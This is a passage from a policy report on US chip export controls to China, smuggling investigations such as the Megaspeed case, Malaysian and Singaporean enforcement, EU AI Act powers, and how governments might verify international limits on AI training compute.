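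The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) sets three conditions for applicants: production for China must not use up factory capacity needed for American customers, the buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) also reports a cap on shipments at half the quantity shipped to American customers, and a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States. None of these conditions limits how large a model the buyer may train.

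By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The US Defense Department has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. If Alibaba's 75,000 chips were all H200s, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days at 40% utilisation. A compute report could therefore reveal a training run on chips that BIS had approved.

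The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster. BIS has publicly defended the process, pointing to the extra security requirements. Both accounts could be true, since strict requirements don't guarantee that staff have time to check them.

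China received far fewer chips than BIS approved, largely because Beijing limited imports. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been minimal. China began admitting H200s case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200s and related chips in the three months to 25 October. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

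Reuters also reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even if the whole $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each, and an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Earlier sales can't explain much of the difference if Kessler was right in July. Nvidia may not have booked most of the sales yet, or the number of chips may be wrong. Officials should be wary of using the 600,000 figure to estimate what Chinese developers can train.

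### The worldwide system that BIS dropped

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. It divided the world into three tiers. About 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained almost completely shut out. Most other countries got a national allowance of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, and data-centre companies that passed a security review could obtain more.

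Under that system, chips smuggled out of Malaysia would have used up part of Malaysia's allowance, giving its government a reason to stop the smuggling. However, the rule also restricted countries that had no known smuggling problem. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American partners protested before BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. Kessler had already told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned a replacement.

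The rule would also have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some trained in other countries on American chips. On paper, this would have given the US government legal control over the models produced by some foreign training runs as well as over the hardware. Holland & Knight confirms that BIS has removed both parts.

Losing the control on model weights probably matters less to officials than it seems. The control exempted published weights, so it would not have applied to Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer could have escaped it by giving its model away, the outcome that worries security agencies most. Weights are also files, so a developer can copy them to another country without a customs officer seeing them.

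### Putting a company on the Entity List

A destination licence treats every buyer in a country alike, whereas the Entity List names specific organisations. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury adds organisations by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add one, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation is involved in activities against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This is a much lower standard than proof of a crime, and the committee doesn't have to hear from the organisation first.

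A compute report could supply some of those facts, such as a payment that links a data centre's tenant to a military institute. The size of the tenant's cluster would add little. The committee also needs the right name, because a shell company that isn't on the list can keep buying until someone connects it to its owner. Rajah & Tann Asia's *US Extends Export Restrictions to Affiliates of Restricted Parties* describes how BIS tried to close this gap in 2025 by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2025, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended that extension for a year, so anyone relying on it would have to check whether the suspension has ended.

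Once BIS lists an organisation, nobody may supply it with the American goods, software or technology named in its entry without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Some companies face broader restrictions. When BIS listed 13 Chinese organisations for their work on AI chips in October 2023, it also barred foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, from supplying those organisations anywhere in the world, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

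A listed developer can still hire engineers, raise money from foreign investors, buy Chinese chips and publish models that Americans can download. Under BIS's old view of cloud computing, it could also rent computing power.

BIS listed Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, saying that its AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said that this had no factual basis and that the listing would not substantially affect its business. It released an open-weight model, GLM-4.5, that July and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. GLM-5.3, which did well in NIST's hacking tests, followed in August 2026, 19 months after the BIS listing.

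The listing didn't stop Z.ai from building near-frontier models. It is harder to tell whether it slowed the company, since nobody knows what Z.ai would have released otherwise. Its effect was limited because Z.ai, as a Chinese company, already needed a licence for advanced chips. Z.ai mainly lost access to ordinary American equipment and software, and lost partners who prefer to avoid listed companies. An Entity List designation would hurt a trader in Singapore much more, because it could otherwise buy many American goods freely.

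### Prosecuting diversion: the Megaspeed case

A company that wilfully breaks the export rules commits a crime, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. The best-known current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers.

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation in November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore police and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The departments refer to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", and Business Today's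 *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that they announced no charges.

The more serious claims come from the press. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* recounts an allegation from October 2025 that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. It also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether someone made false declarations about servers. No court has made a finding against Megaspeed on any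 of these claims.

Prosecution can take too long to stop a training run, whatever the verdict. About two years passed between the start of the American investigation and the November statement, long enough for eight 90-day runs in a row. Prosecution can still deter other smugglers. The same statement lists 17 defendants charged in six other investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars in total, though these are also charges rather than convictions.

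BIS could have listed Megaspeed without waiting for a trial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that his department wanted restrictions on the company and that Commerce had been slow. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. If so, diplomacy as well as evidence affected the decision, and officials with strong evidence against a company may still have to wait until after a summit to list it.

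### Access to European and government customers

The European Union can't stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, but it can set conditions for offering the model to Europeans. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act to:

- require the developer to hand over documents and information about the model;
- evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access through an online interface or to the source code;
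- ask the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed;
- ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

If a developer refuses to provide information, give access or comply with one of these measures, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. But the Commission may struggle to collect the fine from a company with no assets or customers in Europe.

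Of the measures in this group, only these powers can get an outside evaluator more access to a foreign model than the developer offers to everyone. They work best against a company that sells an online service, because withdrawal ends the service but leaves published weights in circulation. A developer that expects trouble may also skip the European market, leaving the Commission with little power over it.

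Some governments have instead restricted their own use of foreign models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and the Czech government imposed a similar ban that July, both mainly over concerns about how users' data was handled. A government can impose such a ban within days and without evidence about training. The ban protects official information and reduces the developer's customer base, but a well-funded developer with a large home market will hardly change its training plans because of it.

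### Do chip controls slow Chinese training?

Chip controls can slow training only if they leave developers with fewer useful chips, so their effect depends first on domestic production and smuggling. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly four-fifths the peak speed of an H100, so 200,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, around twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's upper limit.

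Estimates of smuggling are even rougher. In a 2025 CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for four of the 32,500-chip clusters in the earlier examples. That many chips would matter a great deal to one developer but much less to a whole industry. Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia.

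Chinese developers themselves have described a shortage of compute. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. At a Beijing conference the following month, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

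These accounts are somewhat credible because they come from people with direct knowledge and are consistent with each other. Developers can blame a chip shortage for a disappointing model, but the DeepSeek report is more convincing because it explains one specific weakness.

The test results are harder to interpret. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models. Export controls could explain that lag if they slow training, but so could American companies' greater money and experience. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the frontier shrank between 2025 and 2026. The H200 policy can't explain the narrowing, because hardly any H200s had reached China when those models came out. Possible explanations include rented chips, smuggling, distillation and better methods.

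If ChinaTalk's account of Blackwell "fingerprints" is right, several leading Chinese models were trained on chips that China was never supposed to buy. Their quality would then show that the controls leaked, rather than that Chinese developers could have done as well without American chips. The evidence that controls make Chinese frontier training harder is fairly good. The evidence for any specific estimate of the delay in months is poor, because nobody can observe the same companies without the controls.

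### Substitution

Nvidia has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps its Chinese competitors. A developer that can't count on getting Nvidia's chips has to write software for Huawei's, and then has less reason to switch back. Its orders also help fund Huawei's next generation of chips. If the argument is right, officials who restrict chips over one worrying training run could lose much of their influence over later runs.

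The H200 experience supports part of this. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that when Washington finally offered the chip, Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By August, the headline of James's article claimed that Chinese chips had cornered the domestic market.

But the same events also support the opposite view, that selling more chips may do little to discourage a substitution policy Beijing wants for its own reasons, while giving Chinese developers more compute in the meantime. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and it kept favouring domestic chips after Washington relaxed those controls. Its internet companies still needed more computing power, and some obtained H200s when Beijing let them. Measured by 16-bit speed, the chips BIS had approved by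 May 2026 were equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s, compared with about 480,000 for Huawei's planned 910C output for the whole year.

Washington also restricts the machines and memory that China needs to make AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the December 2024 controls as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. A ban on Nvidia chips can increase demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can sell only as many as its suppliers can make. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's policy, and Huawei's production plans suggest a faster pace than he implied.

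The substitution argument is therefore strong about demand for Chinese chips but weaker about their supply. It would be much stronger if Chinese factories could make advanced chips and memory in large numbers without foreign equipment. Until then, refusing a shipment probably deprives Chinese developers of more compute than extra Huawei production can replace.

### The next run rather than this one

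These restrictions do little to affect a training run that has already started. Suppose a developer in China owns 32,500 H100s and is 30 days into a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. If BIS refuses a licence for another 30,000 chips, the developer still finishes on schedule. The new chips would have taken time to deliver, install and test, and few developers would rebuild a working cluster in the middle of a run.

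The refusal affects the developer's next model. If the developer wants to use four times as much compute for it, it needs 130,000 H100s to finish training in 90 days. With its existing 32,500, training would take almost a year. The developer can make up part of the difference with better algorithms, Chinese chips or rented capacity.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows that export controls can take more than a year to affect new models. After the first American controls in 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100. In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange threshold that had exempted the H800, and the ban took effect on 17 November. DeepSeek released V3, trained on H800s, in December 2024. V3 is therefore poor evidence of how well the 2023 controls worked, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s before the ban.

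Buyers who expect a restriction can also delay its effect further by stockpiling chips, which gives BIS a reason to act with little warning. But even a sudden ban leaves every installed chip running, probably for several years. An official who receives a compute report in April should therefore base chip licence decisions on what the developer could train next year, and use other measures to affect the model due in June.

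## Coordinating with other governments

An official who learns of a foreign training run has reasons to tell other governments about it. The host country can send its own police and inspectors into the data centre, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security can't enter one in Malaysia, for example, without permission. Allies have their own compute providers, which might accept a customer that has lost its account elsewhere. The developer's government has the most authority over the developer, but it may also want the model most. Sharing the information is risky because any recipient can leak it, use it commercially or warn the developer.

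### What only the host country can do

A host government can count the chips in a building, order the operator to hand over its contracts and access logs, and prosecute people who lied about the chips. Singapore has gone furthest with prosecution. In February 2025 its police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip about servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

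Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the latest charges concern 917 servers worth more than US$100 million. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, there would be about 7,300 chips, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 40 days or 10^26 in 13 months. The true number is probably lower, because the servers cost roughly $110,000 each, much less than eight-chip H100 servers usually do, and the authorities don't claim that all of them contained Nvidia chips.

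The charges allege fraud, not a breach of export controls. Prosecutors accuse executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore business, of defrauding Dell, Super Micro and Asus by telling them that one of the group's companies would be the final user of the servers. The group's former chief executive and three of its companies are contesting all the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors need an offence under Singapore law. They couldn't use fraud law against a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese developer, because it hasn't lied to anyone.

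Malaysia had the same difficulty with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centres, he could not see what law would apply (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The Malaysian ministry then had data-centre operators told not to host, rent space to or serve any of the seven companies (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, The Straits Times, 2026).

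That notice goes further than the American listing, which restricts the supply of American goods to the companies but doesn't by itself stop a landlord from housing their servers. If officials want to end a training run in Malaysia, a notice from the Malaysian government may work faster than an American licence rule. But the notice's legal force is uncertain. The ministry promised action against anyone who had broken a law, which leaves open whether ignoring the notice would break one.

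### Two investigations of one company

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed shows how much help a host country may need from abroad. The police wanted to know whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on to another country. The companies' own declarations weren't enough to establish this, so the police needed records from the American supplier, Super Micro, and from the destination countries. Singapore says it asked American authorities in July 2025 for help getting Super Micro to cooperate, and repeated the request several times from September. It had received only "limited information or assistance" by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

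In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that a former Megaspeed chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport, and she left the same day. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

The Americans may have had a reason to hold back, since prosecutors often withhold documents while a case is open. In March the Justice Department announced the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder and two others, accusing them of routing about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. But the two countries had also begun their investigations without coordinating. The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and Singapore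 since February 2025, yet Singapore says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security came to inspect the company.

Malaysia's role is also unclear. Singapore says it sought information from the destination countries, and the servers' declared destination was Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November 2026 that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements can be true if Singapore asked informally. Even so, nearly two years into the investigation, the three governments did not agree on what requests had been made.

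Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was working on a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This would let Singapore help the United States without applying US law itself. It would help Singapore's own cases only if the United States shared information in return.

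### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit before American AI chips leave the country. But it doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their end users, so customs officers are supposed to enforce the permit rule without a reliable record of which chips entered the country.

In November 2026 Johari announced a law to fill the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that operators would have to disclose the number of AI chips they import, their power use, their site locations and their largest customers for the life of each site. They would also pay for all the electricity they reserve, so a company that claims a large site and leaves it half empty would lose money.

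Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia's government hopes to catch such smugglers by comparing imports with electricity use. Suppose a tenant imports 18,000 H100s, which would draw about 20 megawatts including overhead, but the building never draws more than 5. Most of the chips must be idle, still in their boxes or gone, so inspectors would have good reason to visit.

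Power use is much weaker evidence of how many chips a site holds. Tom's Hardware points out that the H100 is rated at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, that neither always draws its rated power, and that the other equipment varies. If overhead grows in proportion to chip power, 20 megawatts could supply about 18,000 H100s or 12,700 B200s. Because the B200 is faster, the B200 site would have about 60% more computing power. An inspector would need to count the chips and record their serial numbers, and Johari didn't say whether the law would provide for either.

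The duty will cover only chips subject to American controls, so the operator of a site full of Huawei chips could leave them out of its declaration. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027, too late for the February deadline under the remote access rule. In late November the trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the article, explained that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

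The US government has some of the information Malaysia lacks. On 1 December Johari asked the US for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, telling Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS should be able to compile much of that list from exporters' monthly reports and licence applications. US law keeps licence files confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release them on finding that doing so is in the national interest. An exchange would help both governments, because BIS knows what exporters shipped and Malaysia can check whether it is still there.

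### What a host country risks

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each accounted for around RM38 billion. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia may lose those customers if it acts on an American request, but if it refuses, BIS can take its poor cooperation into account when deciding on chip licences. China has also threatened countermeasures in the wider dispute over AI.

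Investors reacted before Malaysia had taken any action. YTL Power, whose data-centre subsidiary works with Nvidia, lost about an eighth of its market value within a week in November as investors tried to guess how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

Malaysia as a whole may lose less than its data centre operators with Chinese tenants. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect Google, Amazon and Microsoft to keep building there, and qualifying American companies are exempt from the new licence requirement. But a host country that replaces Chinese tenants with American ones becomes more dependent on US government decisions.

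A host government can more easily defend enforcing its own law than obeying a foreign one, so a request for help will probably go further if it identifies a possible local offence, such as a false customs declaration. The request should also contain enough evidence for local police to start investigating. Singapore had the legal powers and was willing to investigate, but still couldn't establish where the servers went.

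### Exchanging reports among allies

If only one country requires compute reports, a developer that wants to avoid them can rent compute in another country. Similar rules in several countries don't solve this by themselves. Suppose six countries each require a report at 10^26 FLOP but never compare their records. A developer that splits its run among them can perform just under 10^26 FLOP in each, for a total of almost 6 × 10^26, without triggering a report. With *n* countries and a threshold *T*, the unreported total can reach almost *n* × *T*, and it has no limit if one of the countries requires no reports.

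Exchanging reports wouldn't reveal a training run split across countries so that each part falls below the reporting threshold, because no reports would be filed. To detect such runs, governments need a threshold well below the size that worries them. If a run of size *T* is split among *n* countries, at least one country hosts *T*/*n* or more. Six countries that want to detect every run of 10^26 operations therefore need a threshold of about 1.7 × 10^25. That is close to the European Union's existing threshold of 10^25, though the EU requires developers, rather than compute providers, to report. To add up the whole run, the countries would need an even lower threshold.

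Reports from different countries also have to contain the same information. A developer may operate through one company in Singapore and another in Germany, so each report needs the name of the customer's ultimate owner, the compute used so far, the rate of use and the date use began. One office then has to add up the compute for each owner.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check for that notification before supplying a large cluster. A customer that had not given notice could rent only small amounts of compute. The board, a group of independent scientists, considers the system technically feasible but does not address the politics. It also warns that developers can get around some hardware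 checks by renting in another jurisdiction.

Trade secrets are one obstacle to sharing compute reports with other governments. A provider's usage records show when a customer is training and roughly how large its next model will be, which a competitor would like to know. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can give confidential information to regulators outside the EU only if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. European privacy law is a narrower obstacle because it mostly doesn't cover facts about companies. It does protect information about people, including an individual owner or an engineer whose log-ins appear in the records.

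Commercial rivalry may be harder to overcome, because a European or Asian provider that reports its customers to Washington gives information to the home government of its largest competitors. The remote access rule makes this worse because it does not cover data centres in the United States. An ally could reasonably ask why its own providers should give up customers who can move to those data centres.

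Allies already share test results, which is easier than sharing compute reports. For example, the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3. But the model was already open to the public, and the results didn't reveal any provider's customers.

### Institutions built on access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes more permanent arrangements. He starts with national rules under which developers would notify their government before a frontier run, and might later have to submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. He then adds three international institutions, two of them modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites, and under the NPT most countries have given up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear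 technology.

| Proposal | What it would do | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA | Align national rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI | Training compute determines which runs fall under the rules; inspectors audit data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT | Bar countries without a certified system of rules from importing advanced chips | Chips are the reward for joining; a registry tracks each one |
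| Allied public-private partnership led by the United States | Carry out frontier runs jointly at well-protected sites | Members pool money and chips, and gain access to the cluster |

All three depend on the same incentive, which is that a country or company that stays outside can't get enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary parts. Each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

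He expects the institutions to grow out of existing ones over years or decades. The agency would develop from the network of government AI safety institutes and begin by testing models. Trial inspections of data centres would come much later. The chip agreement would start by giving every advanced chip a unique identifier, then add random audits and records of each change of owner. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

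Belfield's incentive, the threat of withholding chips from countries that refuse inspections, is weakest for China, the country in most of the cases discussed here. Countries with no chip industry have to import chips, but China makes its own and has limited imports of the H200 when Washington was willing to sell it. China might still accept inspections to obtain better chips than Huawei can supply, but the incentive would shrink as Chinese production improves.

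Some of the support for Belfield's argument has also weakened since 2024. Trump has revoked the executive order that created the American duty to notify the government. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other measure to making chip access conditional worldwide, but BIS withdrew it after protests from industry and partner countries. Belfield says his scenarios become much less persuasive if scaling stops working, algorithms improve a great deal, or developers can spread training over many sites. DeepSeek has already trained a capable model, V3, with less than half the compute of the European threshold.

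The partnership depends least on Chinese consent, but it would do little about a Chinese training run and might even give Beijing a reason to speed up. Belfield argues that a joint allied project could be less adversarial than one run by a single country, but a developer excluded from it may see little difference.

### Approaching the developer's government

The simplest way to approach the developer's government is to notify it. American officials could tell Beijing that they believe a certain company is training a very large model and ask whether Chinese regulators know about it. The regulators may have less information than outsiders assume, especially if the company has rented the chips abroad through a subsidiary. But the message would reveal that Washington has a source, and a detail such as the number of chips might identify it. Beijing might also pass the warning on to the company.

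Assurances are promises about how the developer will handle the model, and some are far easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a developer has kept a promise not to publish the weights before a certain date, but a promise that the army will never use the model is almost impossible to check from outside. Z.ai chose on its own to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Asking for four or six weeks would give evaluators and defenders more time, and the developer could still finish training.

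An incident channel is a permanent line of communication that either government can use when something goes wrong, such as an AI system attacking the other country's networks. It is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. A training run isn't an incident in this sense, so governments could use the channel to share a compute report only if both agreed that very large runs require notification.

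Reciprocal limits are the most demanding approach, because both governments would restrict their own developers. Washington would have to offer something that matters to Beijing, such as a ceiling on the size of American training runs. Beijing can also ask for the same in return under the other approaches, such as early access to an American model if Washington asks for early access to a Chinese one.

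### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel when they met in Washington in September 2026, and discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the White House's September wording, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese State Council's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the Shenzhen meeting, and the news agency Xinhua gave the Chinese one, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

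| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Shenzhen meeting | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions autonomously | Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

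The September accounts are almost the same. The Shenzhen accounts are compatible, but Bessent described a specific agreement about military decisions, while Xinhua reported a broader statement by Xi. Trump went further than Bessent. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulation, though he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or a duty to report it.

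The channel still lacks working rules. In late September InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the White House had given no starting date and that no one had defined which incidents would justify using the channel or what information would be shared. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Whether the first dialogue has taken place depends on what counts as one. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, reports that the two sides discussed AI during a round of trade consultations, before the leaders announced the new forum. The Korea Times took the "next" exchange to mean the Shenzhen summit. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue, according to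 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI at the summit, but by early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session with its own delegations and agenda.

Bessent expects the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they did, Chinese and American evaluators might at least agree on what counts as a dangerous result. Bessent treats this cooperation as separate from competition, saying that the military agreement would not affect the race for AI supremacy. The Commerce Department announced its latest chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still went ahead.

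### Checking a limit on training

Suppose that the two governments went much further and agreed that nobody in either country would use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model during the next year. Neither would rely on the other's word, so inspectors would first need to know how many chips each country has. Any chips missing from the count could do secret training:

hidden FLOP = total chips × share missing from the count × working speed × time

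A high limit on training compute is easier to verify than a low one. Suppose a country has chips equal to two million H100s and inspectors fail to count 2% of them. At 40% utilisation, the uncounted chips, equal to 40,000 H100s, could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 5 × 10^26 in a year. Inspectors could tolerate that error under a limit of 10^27 FLOP but not under a limit of 10^26.

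The UN board says TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so its records and its customers' records would cover most of the supply. Counting chips made in China would require access to Chinese factories. Smuggled chips would be missing from the buyer's official records, and the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024 is more than three times the margin in the example. Governments have shipment records for some chips, but there is no shared registry.

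Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample of the registered chips. If 5% of the chips have left a large site, a sample of 60 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% have left, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. They must choose the serial numbers themselves and arrive before the operator can bring in replacements. BIS already carries out checks after shipment, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025, but no agreement gives the United States and China the right to inspect each other's data centres.

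Electricity records would also help establish the most each site could have computed. At the 1,100 watts per H100 assumed earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 780 gigawatt-hours, or perhaps 490 on B200s. A site that used 100 gigawatt-hours in a year can't have exceeded the limit alone with either chip. For larger sites, the power methods that Kimpson and colleagues and Gargiulo and Kulp tested might help distinguish training from inference. The UN board suggests fitting existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and devices that measure traffic between chips, though these could not show what the chips were computing.

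The hardest step is showing that a large site used its chips for many permitted jobs rather than one forbidden run. Developers could keep logs that are hard to falsify, but an inspector who reads detailed logs may learn trade or military secrets. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit that would let an auditor learn whether a chip is in use without learning what it is computing. The auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

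Recent chips also offer confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. An evaluator could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UN board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a state. It also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together for their most sensitive work. Experts disagree about whether special verification hardware could work between rival governments. The board reports that the most optimistic estimate is two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible.

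### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Inspections, meters and logs work only at sites that inspectors know about, so a government that meant to cheat would train in a building it had not declared. Other evidence could reveal that building. Satellites can show substations and cooling equipment, power companies know who uses a lot of electricity, and employees may talk, which is why the UN board includes whistleblower protection among its methods.

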